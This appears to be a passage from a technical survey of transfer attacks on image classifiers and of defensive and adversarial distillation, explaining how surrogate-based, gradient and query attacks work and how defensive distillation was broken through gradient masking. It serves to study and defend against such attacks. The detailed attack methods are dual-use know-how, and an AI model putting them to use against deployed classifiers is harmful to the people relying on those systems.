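# Adversarial distillation and multi-domain defences against black-box transfer attacks

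## What transfer attacks are and what a defence must do

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the classifier mislabels it while a person still recognises what it shows. In a transfer attack, attackers make such pictures for a classifier whose internals they have never seen, called the target model. They change a picture until a model of their own, called the surrogate model, mislabels it, then send the result to the target model, which often mislabels it too.

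One family of defences, adversarial distillation, trains the target on attacked pictures, using the class probabilities of a second, more robust model as labels. Another, loosely called multi-domain defence, filters or analyses the incoming picture both as pixels and as a sum of frequencies.

### What the attacker may change and what the attacker can see

Without a limit the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could simply paste in a picture of something else. Most work on images sets the limit with the L-infinity norm, which is the size of the largest change to any single value in the picture:

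$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, the array of changes that the attacker adds to the picture $x$, and $\epsilon$ is the limit. A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale this range to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 steps in either direction. For example, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, allow twice as much change, 16/255, in their benchmark of transfer attacks. The norm is a rough stand-in for what a person would notice. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, note that measured robustness can change significantly with the limit, so a score is hard to interpret unless the limit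 is reported with it.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the target. A white-box attacker has full access, including to the target's parameters and gradients. The gradient shows how to change each pixel value to raise the target's error fastest, and following it step by step is the most direct way to make the model fail. Few real attackers have this access. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by the US standards agency NIST (2025), the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

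A query attack works without gradients. The attacker repeatedly sends pictures to the target and uses each response, which may be a score for every class or only the final label, to improve the perturbation. According to NIST, recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A transfer attack may need none, because the attacker crafts the perturbation entirely on the surrogate. The literature calls both attacks "black-box", but a defence can stop one without stopping the other.

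The distinction between them is less clear when the attacker uses the target to build the surrogate. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used the target to label a small set of inputs and trained a surrogate on the results. They then shifted each input in the direction in which the surrogate's output changed fastest, had the target label the new inputs, and repeated the process. A model hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the resulting adversarial examples, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. In *Contract And Conquer*, when an example fails on the target, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) add it to the surrogate's training data, shrink the region they search, and try again. They prove that, under mild assumptions about the surrogate, this loop finds a working example within a fixed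 number of rounds. Anyone who claims that a defence resists transfer attacks should therefore state whether the attacker could use the target to label training data.

### Why an example made on one model fools another

Adversarial examples often transfer between models, but less often when the perturbation is very small or the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, made adversarial examples on each of five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested them on the other four, which labelled only 5% to 39% of them correctly. The perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 steps out of 255, whereas a limit of 16/255 would allow no value to change by more than 16 steps. Examples with very small distortion fooled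 the model they were made on but transferred poorly. Forcing a particular wrong label was far harder than forcing any wrong label. At most 4% of the targeted examples made on a single surrogate produced the chosen label on another model.

Adversarial examples transfer partly because the decision boundaries of different models lie close together. A classifier's decision boundary is the surface, in the space of all possible images, where its label changes. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured the distance between models' boundaries on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Starting from an image and moving in the adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary was an average of 1.64 away, and the target's boundary was only 0.32 from the surrogate's. An attacker who goes slightly past the first boundary has therefore usually crossed the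 second. When the target had undergone an early form of adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63, still far too small to stop perturbations of size 5.

Findings differ on whether the gradients of the two models also align. Papernot and colleagues observed that their surrogates' gradients correlated with the target's. Liu and colleagues found the gradients of their ImageNet models almost orthogonal, even though the decision boundaries aligned well. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the first group had trained the surrogate on the target's own answers, and because a gradient describes the slope at one point, whereas an attack only needs to end up on the wrong side of the boundary. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) lists gradient alignment as one of three factors, along with the size of the target's gradients and the variance of the surrogate's loss. If the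 surrogate's loss surface is irregular, the attack tends to get stuck in a local optimum that does not carry over to other models.

The best-known explanation for why independently trained models have similar boundaries is that they learn the same fragile patterns from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a pattern a non-robust feature if it predicts the label but a small perturbation can reverse that correlation. To test the explanation, they took training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, perturbed each one until a standard model misclassified it, and relabelled it with the wrong class. Every label in the new set looks wrong to a person. A new model trained on this set still reached 43.7% accuracy on ordinary test images, where guessing would give 10%, so the perturbations must have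 carried usable information about the classes. They then compared five architectures and found that the better an architecture learned from the mislabelled set, the more often adversarial examples from the original model transferred to it. This trend fits the explanation, but five architectures are limited evidence.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that not all adversarial examples come from features. He built perturbations that fool one model while a group of similar models still gives the right answer. With perturbations limited to 8/255, they fooled the model they were built for 98.6% of the time but transferred to a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time. A standard attack transferred 52.1% of the time. Models trained on Nakkiran's examples learned almost nothing about the real classes. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all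 adversarial examples come from features, and that examples which neither transfer nor teach a model anything strengthen the link between transfer and features. Their argument seems the stronger one on transfer. A defence meant only for transfer attacks can ignore examples that do not transfer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a more difficult objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They extracted non-robust features from ordinary supervised classifiers and gave them to models trained in other ways, such as by filling in masked parts of an image. With these features, the worst-affected of four training methods kept about 31% of its raw-image accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 79% with robust features. Adversarial examples also hardly transferred from one training method to another. If these results hold up, the weakness that models share comes only partly from the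 data, and partly from their being trained in the same way.

The newest account, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), starts from the fact that a network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. A perturbation aimed at one concept then disturbs others. In small synthetic networks, correlations in the training data determined the pattern of overlap. Transfer between separately trained networks rose from 5% with uncorrelated data to 98% when the correlations forced nearly the same arrangement on every network. The transfer figures come only from these toy networks, but the researchers also showed that similar overlaps recur from one training run to the next in real image classifiers. They still call transferability "incompletely understood".

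An accurate model can resist transfer attacks even if it is vulnerable to white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples do not transfer between linear and quadratic models. Resistance to transfer also depends on the pair of models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples transfer better from adversarially trained surrogates than from standard ones, especially to other adversarially trained models, which rely on the same regions of the image.

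### Logits, softmax and the two losses

Training a defence means choosing a number to push down, and in this field it is nearly always cross-entropy or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take a classifier with three classes: cat, dog and truck. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, a logit, and for some picture of a cat the logits are $z = (2, 1, -1)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

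$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48, so the probabilities are 0.705 for cat, 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for truck. (Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 beforehand would flatten them.)

The cross-entropy loss between these probabilities and a training label $q$ is $-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$. The ordinary label puts all its weight on cat, so only one term is nonzero and the loss is $-\ln 0.705 = 0.349$. A gradient-based attacker looks for a perturbation that raises this loss. Suppose one changes the logits to $(1, 2, -1)$. The classifier then predicts "dog", the probability of cat drops to 0.259, and the loss rises to 1.349.

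A teacher model supplies a soft label instead, a probability for every class, for example $q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$. KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The KL divergence is 0.051 for the clean picture and 0.351 for the attacked one. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match, so minimising it does not push the student's probability for the cat above 60%, whereas training on the ordinary label would keep pushing it towards 100%. KL divergence equals the cross-entropy with the soft label minus the entropy of that label, which is 0.949 − 0.898 for the clean picture. As long as the teacher's label stays fixed, minimising the KL divergence or the cross-entropy trains the same student. The order of the arguments matters, since swapping $q$ and $p$ gives 0.040 instead of 0.051.

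### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training loop. Its objective, which Ilyas and colleagues take over from earlier work by Aleksander Mądry and others, has this form when the limit is an L-infinity norm:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y) \right]$$

Here $L_\theta$ is the loss, usually cross-entropy, of a model with parameters $\theta$. The inner maximum is the highest loss that a permitted perturbation of picture $x$ with label $y$ can cause in the current model. It can't be computed exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it, commonly with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step along the sign of the gradient and clips the result back inside the limit. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss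 over the data $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower that average. The method takes a lot of computation because every update needs several attack steps first, and NIST lists lower accuracy on clean images as another common drawback. Adversarial distillation keeps the same structure and adds the teacher's soft label to the loss.

The inner maximum covers every perturbation within the limit, whatever its source, so a model that withstands the worst one also withstands every transfer attack under the same limit. However, the search for the worst perturbation can fail if the model's gradients are uninformative, a fault called gradient masking. The harmful perturbations then remain, and an attacker can find them using a surrogate model.

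### What the scores count

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Attack success rate measures misclassifications instead, but papers define it in different ways. Wang and colleagues define it as the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies, which includes images it would have got wrong without the attack. Suppose a target misclassifies 200 of 1,000 clean images and an attack makes it misclassify 300 more. Their formula gives a success rate of 50%, while counting only the images that the target classified correctly before the attack gives 300 out of 800, or 37.5%. Liu and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using only images that all five of their models classified correctly.

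Worst-case robust accuracy is usually measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that the public benchmark RobustBench also uses. Cox and Bunzel list two gradient-based methods, APGD and FAB, and a query method, Square Attack, among its attacks. None of these uses a surrogate, so a high AutoAttack score suggests resistance to transfer at the same perturbation limit, provided the model does not mask its gradients. A low score does not show whether the model resists transfer. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a study of detectors for faked images, cautions that a low success rate in a transfer test may reflect a poorly matched surrogate rather than any robustness in the target.

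### Domains, and the order of the defender's choices

In "multi-domain defence", a domain is a way of representing an input. NIST uses the word differently, for fields of application such as audio, video or cybersecurity, and elsewhere in machine learning it often means a type of dataset. The same picture can be represented in the pixel domain as a grid of colour values, or in the frequency domain as a sum of slow variations, like a sky that fades towards the horizon, and fast ones, like the texture of fur. The term "multi-domain defence" covers systems that filter in one representation and classify in the other, systems that compare the two, and some that just stack unrelated steps, so readers can infer little from it about how a given defence works.

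The builder of a defence must first decide how to train the target model, because training determines which perturbations it can withstand without other defences. If the method uses a teacher, the builder must choose it next, since the student learns from the teacher's soft labels, including its mistakes. The builder then decides whether to filter or purify the input and which frequencies to remove, which also degrades clean images somewhat. Combining defences makes sense only after these decisions, and requires evidence that the defences fail on different attacks. Testing comes last, but the builder should set its terms at the start: the perturbation limit, the surrogate models, and whether the attacker knows about the defence.

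## Defensive distillation and how it was broken

Defensive distillation trains a network on soft labels, without adversarial examples. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed it as a low-overhead change to ordinary training, and the first tests suggested that it stopped almost every attack. In 2016 it failed against both white-box and transfer attacks, and it is not a reliable defence. It still matters to people building defences because adversarial distillation reuses its soft labels and temperature, and because it is the clearest example of a defence that hid a network's gradients without fixing the network's errors.

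### Training twice at a high temperature

Distillation began as a way to compress models. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues trained a small network on the class probabilities of a large one, so that the small network came close to the large one's accuracy. Papernot and colleagues wanted resistance to attack instead of compression, so they gave both networks the same architecture. The method depends on the temperature $T$, which divides the logits before the softmax:

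$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

The logits (2, 1, −1) from the earlier cat picture give probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 at $T = 1$. At $T = 5$ they give 0.422, 0.346 and 0.232, and at $T = 100$ the three probabilities are almost equal, at 0.338, 0.334 and 0.328. Their order never changes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at a high temperature $T$.
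2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and keep its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on these soft labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network, the distilled network, to classify new images.

The last step was the source of the apparent robustness, even though dividing every logit by the same number never changes which one is largest.

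### Why soft labels were expected to smooth the model

Papernot and colleagues based part of their argument on the information in soft labels. A badly written 7 may resemble a 1, but the ordinary label still puts all its weight on 7. Training on that label pushes every other output towards zero, which makes the network overconfident. A teacher might instead give 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1. This soft label constrains every output in proportion to its likelihood, so the network should fit individual images less tightly and its outputs should change more gradually around them.

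They pointed out a gap in this argument themselves. The cross-entropy with the teacher's soft labels is lowest when the distilled network's probabilities equal the teacher's. Perfect training would therefore reproduce the teacher, an undefended network, along with all its adversarial examples. They attributed the difference they observed to approximate training and finite data, and said they had not strictly proved that a distilled network generalises better.

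Their other argument concerns the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that records how much each output probability changes with each pixel value. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\ln F_i = \frac{z_i}{T} - \ln \sum_l e^{z_l/T}$$

Differentiating with respect to pixel value $x_j$, and multiplying both sides by $F_i$, gives

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T}\, F_i \left( \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l F_l \frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j} \right)$$

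The bracket compares the slope of one logit with a weighted average of all the slopes. If the logits stay fixed as functions of the image, the bracket stays bounded, and the factor $1/T$ drives the whole expression towards zero as $T$ grows. For the logits (5, 2, 0), the derivative of the first probability with respect to its own logit is 0.051 at $T = 1$ and 0.0023 at $T = 100$. (The decline is not steady. At $T = 2$ the derivative is 0.090, because a little flattening first moves the softmax away from its saturated end. Papernot and colleagues' statement that a higher temperature always shrinks the Jacobian is too strong, though it holds at the high temperatures they recommend.)

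But the finished network runs at temperature 1, so the factor $1/T$ no longer reduces its sensitivity. Papernot and colleagues supposed that training at a high temperature had stored the low sensitivity in the weights, and they left a formal analysis to future work. The derivation also assumes fixed logits, but training at a high temperature can change them.

### The original results

To test the defence, Papernot and colleagues used an attack of their own, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It computes the Jacobian, ranks the pixel values by how strongly each one pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class, changes the best ones by a large amount, and repeats. They stopped it after 112 changed values, which is 14% of an MNIST image. For each dataset they took 100 test images and tried to turn each into all nine wrong classes, making 900 attempts per network. The share that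 succeeded fell steeply with the training temperature:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, $T = 1$ | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, $T = 5$ | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, $T = 20$ | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, $T = 100$ | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. At $T = 20$ it went from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) later tested the defence against a second attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of the gradient. Its success rate on MNIST fell from 88.03% to under 1.5% at $T = 100$.

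In hindsight, temperature separates the strong 2015 results from the weak ones. At $T = 1$ the soft labels gave almost no protection, and on CIFAR-10 the attack did slightly better than against the undefended network. The CIFAR-10 network's highest probability averaged only 0.72 at that temperature, so its labels were still quite different from hard labels. Papernot and colleagues also trained an MNIST network on fixed smoothed labels, with a target of 0.9 for the correct class and a small constant for the others, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They took this as evidence that information about which classes resemble each other protects the network. The $T = 1$ result counts against that reading, because those labels carry the same kind of information.

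At $T = 100$, the gradients' average size was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that distillation had made the network smoother. But they were computing with 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about $10^{-38}$, so most of these gradients were at the edge of what the software could represent.

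### Large logits and vanishing gradients

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the gradients had vanished. During training at temperature $T$, the logits are divided by $T$ before the loss is computed, so the network learns to make them about $T$ times larger than they would otherwise be. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the logits are no longer scaled down, and the softmax receives very large inputs.

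Suppose an ordinary network gives a picture of a cat the logits (5, 2, 0) for cat, dog and truck. The probabilities are 0.9465, 0.0471 and 0.0064. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the probabilities minus the label, or (−0.0535, 0.0471, 0.0064). An attacker can tell from this gradient that lowering the cat logit and raising the dog logit will increase the loss.

A network that reaches the same probabilities while training at $T = 100$ needs the logits (500, 200, 0). At temperature 1, these give dog a probability of about $e^{-300}$, or $10^{-130}$, and truck about $e^{-500}$, or $10^{-217}$. A 32-bit number cannot hold a positive value smaller than about $10^{-45}$, so both round to zero and the probability of cat rounds to exactly 1. The gradient is then (0, 0, 0), which gives the attacker no direction to follow.

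Yet scaling the logits does not change the classifier's decisions. If one network's logits are 100 times another's on every image, the largest logit is always the same one, so the two networks assign the same labels and the same adversarial examples fool both. Distilled networks are not perfect scaled copies of undistilled ones, but their logits are much larger. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average of 5.8 for an undistilled MNIST network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$.

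A version of the JSMA that uses the logits directly avoids the rounding but also fails, because it treats every change in a logit as equally important. If changing a pixel raises the target class by 10 but raises the least likely class by 15, the attack rejects the change, even though the least likely class has no chance of being predicted. Larger logits make this problem worse. Both failures come from the design of the attack and don't show that adversarial examples have become rarer.

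### Attacks that recover the gradient

Carlini and Wagner repaired JSMA by dividing the logits by $T$ before applying the softmax, which turns (500, 200, 0) back into (5, 2, 0) and restores the gradient. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. At $T = 100$, the repaired attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an undistilled network. They warned that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

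Their next paper did away with the softmax altogether. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searched for the smallest perturbation that also makes the following function small, where $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants:

$$f(x') = \max\Big( \max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa \Big)$$

$Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. With logits (500, 200, 0), "dog" as the target and $\kappa = 0$, the function starts at 300 and falls as the two logits approach each other. It contains no exponential, so it doesn't saturate. The attack has three versions, which minimise the number of changed pixels, the Euclidean (L2) length of the perturbation, and the largest change to any value. All three succeeded on 100% of the images tested, on distilled networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

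Distillation made the perturbations somewhat larger. With randomly chosen target classes, the average L2 length rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The largest change to any value on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.013 to 0.023, or from about 3/255 to about 6/255. Carlini and Wagner judged the benefit marginal, which seems right for a defender because 6/255 is still within the common limit of 8/255.

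Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The success of the original JSMA fell as temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. But the average distance to an adversarial example, measured with the new L2 attack, had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why FGSM kept failing on distilled networks even after they divided the logits by $T$.

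### Transfer attacks on distilled networks

All these repairs need access to the target's logits. A transfer attack also broke the defence, and it does not need that access. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues took the surrogate-building attack they had used on MetaMind, Amazon and Google and used it on their own defence. None of those services offered distillation, so the researchers trained their own targets, which were MNIST networks distilled at $T = 5$, 10 and 100. The attacker could see only the label the target gave each input.

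In each round, the attack keeps the images $S_\rho$ that the target has already labelled and adds a copy of each one, shifted by a fixed step $\lambda$:

$$S_{\rho+1} = \{\, x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(J_F[\tilde{O}(x)]) : x \in S_\rho \,\} \cup S_\rho$$

$J_F$ is the Jacobian of the surrogate $F$, $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the target's label for image $x$, and $\lambda$ was 0.1 in the main experiments. The set doubles in each round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds, and labelling each image takes one query. Sampling only some images in later rounds cut the total number of queries to 2,000 in the attacks on Amazon and Google. The surrogate does not need to be very accurate for the attack to work. In the MetaMind experiment, a surrogate whose training set was grown from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad classified only 67% of test images correctly,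 but 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it fooled the target.

Papernot and colleagues attacked the distilled networks with FGSM twice, once using the target's own gradients and once using the surrogate's. The direct attack failed, but their plots of success rate against perturbation size show that the surrogate attack succeeded at every temperature. According to them, distillation flattens the gradients close to the training images, but the undistilled surrogate still has the gradients that FGSM needs.

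They named this weakness gradient masking. A transfer attack needs only the target's decision boundary to lie near the surrogate's, and hiding the gradient does not move the boundary. In the extreme case, scaling the network's logits from (5, 2, 0) to (500, 200, 0) leaves no usable gradient, but every adversarial example for the unscaled network still fools the scaled one.

In the same paper, Papernot and colleagues also tested adversarial training. They trained two MNIST networks on FGSM examples, one with $\epsilon = 0.15$ and one with $\epsilon = 0.3$, and attacked both with $\epsilon = 0.3$. The first misclassified 10.12% of examples made with its own gradients but 38.54% of those transferred from a surrogate. The attacker with less access did better, which is the typical sign of gradient masking. The second network misclassified 0.91% of the direct examples and 1.31% of the transferred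 ones. They concluded that training against very small perturbations mostly masks gradients, and that training against larger ones can block transfer. The protection weakened at $\epsilon = 0.4$, where the second network misclassified 29.56% of the direct examples and 10.30% of the transferred ones.

Carlini and Wagner showed that transfer works even if the attacker never queries the target. They did this by raising $\kappa$ in the function above. With $\kappa = 0$, the attack stops as soon as the wrong class's logit equals the highest of the others, so the example sits on the surrogate's decision boundary and may fall on the correct side of another model's. With a larger $\kappa$, the attack continues until the wrong class's logit is $\kappa$ higher than any other. At $\kappa = 20$, the surrogate assigns the wrong class a probability almost 500 million times that of the next most likely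 class.

Carlini and Wagner first measured transfer without any defence, between two MNIST networks that had each trained on half of the training data. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily from $\kappa = 0$ and levelled off near 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. When they replaced the second network with one distilled at $T = 100$, transfer reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$. The distilled network's inflated logits can't explain this increase, because $\kappa$ is measured on the logits of the undefended surrogate. Distillation therefore made transfer somewhat harder, but an attacker could overcome this by raising $\kappa$ and accepting a larger perturbation.

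Two later papers repeated the test with other attacks. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels. Almost 99% of their attacks transferred from an undefended MNIST network to a distilled one. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tested 9,000 MNIST examples for each value of $\kappa$ against a network distilled at $T = 100$. Hardly any transferred at low $\kappa$, but nearly 98% did at $\kappa = 50$ for an average target class. Testing only low-confidence examples would therefore have made the defence appear to stop transfer attacks.

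A query attack also gets past masked gradients. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the target's final label. It starts from an image that the target already misclassifies, such as random noise, and takes small random steps towards the original picture, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. Against distilled networks, where FGSM failed, it found perturbations with a median squared size per pixel value of 0.0042 on MNIST, compared with 0.0036 for the standard network. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.000013 and 0.0000056. Distillation therefore increased the perturbation's length by about 8% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack also showed a small gain on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10, so some of the benefit may be real, though it is far smaller than the original success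 rates suggested.

### The 2017 extension

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted both failures and redesigned the method. They kept the temperature at 1 throughout, which removes the cause of the oversized logits, and they replaced the teacher's class probabilities with a measure of its uncertainty. To obtain it they used dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons. They ran each training image through the first network $N = 20$ times with dropout on, and measured how much the logits varied around their mean $\bar{z}$:

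$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{m} \sum_{j} \left( z_j^m(x) - \bar{z}_j(x) \right)^2$$

The second network has an extra output, an outlier class for suspicious inputs. Its training label assigns the outlier class a probability of $\alpha\,\sigma(x)/\sigma_{\max}$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the highest uncertainty in the training set, and assigns the rest to the correct class. The paper uses $\alpha = 0.9$, so an image with a tenth of the highest uncertainty gets 0.09 for "outlier" and 0.91 for its true class. The other classes get zero, so the labels no longer contain the information about which classes resemble each other, which was central to the 2015 argument. Another term in the loss addresses very small perturbations.

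The new network classified 97.28% of clean MNIST images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended one, and rejected fewer than 1% of clean images as outliers. Papernot and McDaniel attacked it with FGSM, the JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack. They counted an adversarial example as handled if the network classified it correctly or flagged it as an outlier. The network handled a large fraction of the FGSM and JSMA examples whose perturbations had an L2 length below 4. The undefended network misclassified 90.8% to 96.0% of examples, depending on the attack.

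The black-box test was demanding because the surrogates had the same architecture and training data as the target. Some used the same defence and others had none. Misclassification rates were comparable for transferred examples and direct attacks, and the network flagged the transferred examples as outliers slightly more often. If the defence had merely hidden its gradients, examples from the undefended surrogates should have succeeded much more often than direct attacks, so the results are reasonable evidence that the extension masks gradients less than the original did.

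Papernot and McDaniel's evaluation is weak evidence for using the extension as a defence. They tested only on MNIST and called the evaluation "preliminary". Protection weakened as perturbations grew, and the optimisation attack still succeeded at confidence settings between $\kappa = 2$ and $2.5$. Because the defence can assign an image to the outlier class instead of labelling it, somebody must also decide what the system does with those images.

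### What soft labels do without adversarial examples

Label smoothing allows a cleaner test of soft labels, because it involves neither a teacher nor a temperature. It replaces the ordinary label with a mixture of that label and equal probabilities for all $K$ classes, in proportions $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, showed that the loss then becomes

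$$L = \frac{\alpha}{K} \sum_{i \ne t} M_i + \ln\Big( 1 + \sum_{i \ne t} e^{-M_i} \Big)$$

Here $t$ is the correct class and $M_i$ is its lead over class $i$ in logits. The second term is the ordinary loss, which falls as the leads grow, while the first term rises, so training settles the leads at a fixed size. Fu and colleagues got the best results against PGD with $\alpha = 0.9$, which for ten classes sets the target probability to 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest at a lead of $\ln(0.19/0.09)$, or about 0.75, and they measured logits between roughly −0.08 and 0.7. Label smoothing compresses the logits while defensive distillation inflates them, but both can mislead an attack that follows the gradient.

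On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, their smoothed network kept 74.83% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 51.24% for an adversarially trained network. Stronger attacks reversed the order. Under one of AutoAttack's gradient methods, the smoothed network kept 6.86% and the adversarially trained one 49.35%. Under an attack that chooses its starting points more carefully, they kept 0.15% and 49.13%. Most importantly for defending against transfer attacks, Fu and colleagues also found that label smoothing cannot defend against attacks transferred from an ordinarily trained network.

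This is to be expected, because soft labels only give the network more information about clean training images, such as which other classes each one resembles. They can do this with little loss of accuracy, but they don't indicate what the network should output when someone perturbs an image, and an ordinary teacher would misclassify the perturbed image anyway. Training on adversarial examples supplies that information, but too much label smoothing can still mask the network's gradients and make it look more robust than it is. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) demonstrates this with PGD on an adversarially trained network.

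## Training a student from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarial distillation, unlike defensive distillation, uses adversarial examples in training. A new network, the student, learns to reproduce an adversarially trained teacher's class probabilities on perturbed images. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues proposed the method in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) as a way to make small networks robust. Their largest teacher had 46.2 million parameters. The student had 2.3 million and needed about 1.4% as much arithmetic per image as that teacher.

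### The training loop

Their method, ARD, repeats five steps, and most later methods change only one or two of them:

1. Take a batch of clean images with their labels.
2. Perturb each image to raise the student's loss. ARD takes ten PGD steps of 2/255 from a random start, within a limit of 8/255.
3. Run the teacher, whose weights stay fixed, on the clean images and keep its probabilities as soft labels.
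4. Compute the KL divergence between each soft label and the student's output on the perturbed image.
5. Update the student's weights to lower this loss, then move on to the next batch.

The perturbations must come from the current student, because every update changes which ones work. As a formula, the student minimises the average over the training data of

$$\alpha t^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(T^t(x) \,\|\, S^t(x+\delta)\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{CE}\big(y, S^t(x)\big), \qquad \delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(y, S^t(x+\delta)\big)$$

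Here $T^t$ and $S^t$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature $t$, CE is the cross-entropy, and $y$ is the ordinary label. The weight $\alpha$ is usually 1, which removes the ordinary label from the loss, though the attack still uses that label. Dividing the logits by $t$ shrinks the gradient by roughly $t^2$, so the factor $t^2$ restores its scale.

Goldblum and colleagues used a temperature of 30 on CIFAR-10, which may look like a return to defensive distillation. But there the teacher had itself trained at a high temperature, so its logits were already inflated. An ARD teacher trains at temperature 1, and the student matches its probabilities at $t = 30$ only if the gaps between its logits equal the teacher's. The student therefore ends up with logits of ordinary size. (The formulas below leave the temperature out unless a method depends on it.)

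### What the soft label changes

Suppose the student gives an attacked picture of a cat the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for cat, dog and truck. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, show that the gradient rule for the ordinary label, probabilities minus label, also holds for the KL divergence from a teacher's soft label:

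| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's output | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gradient under the ordinary label (1, 0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
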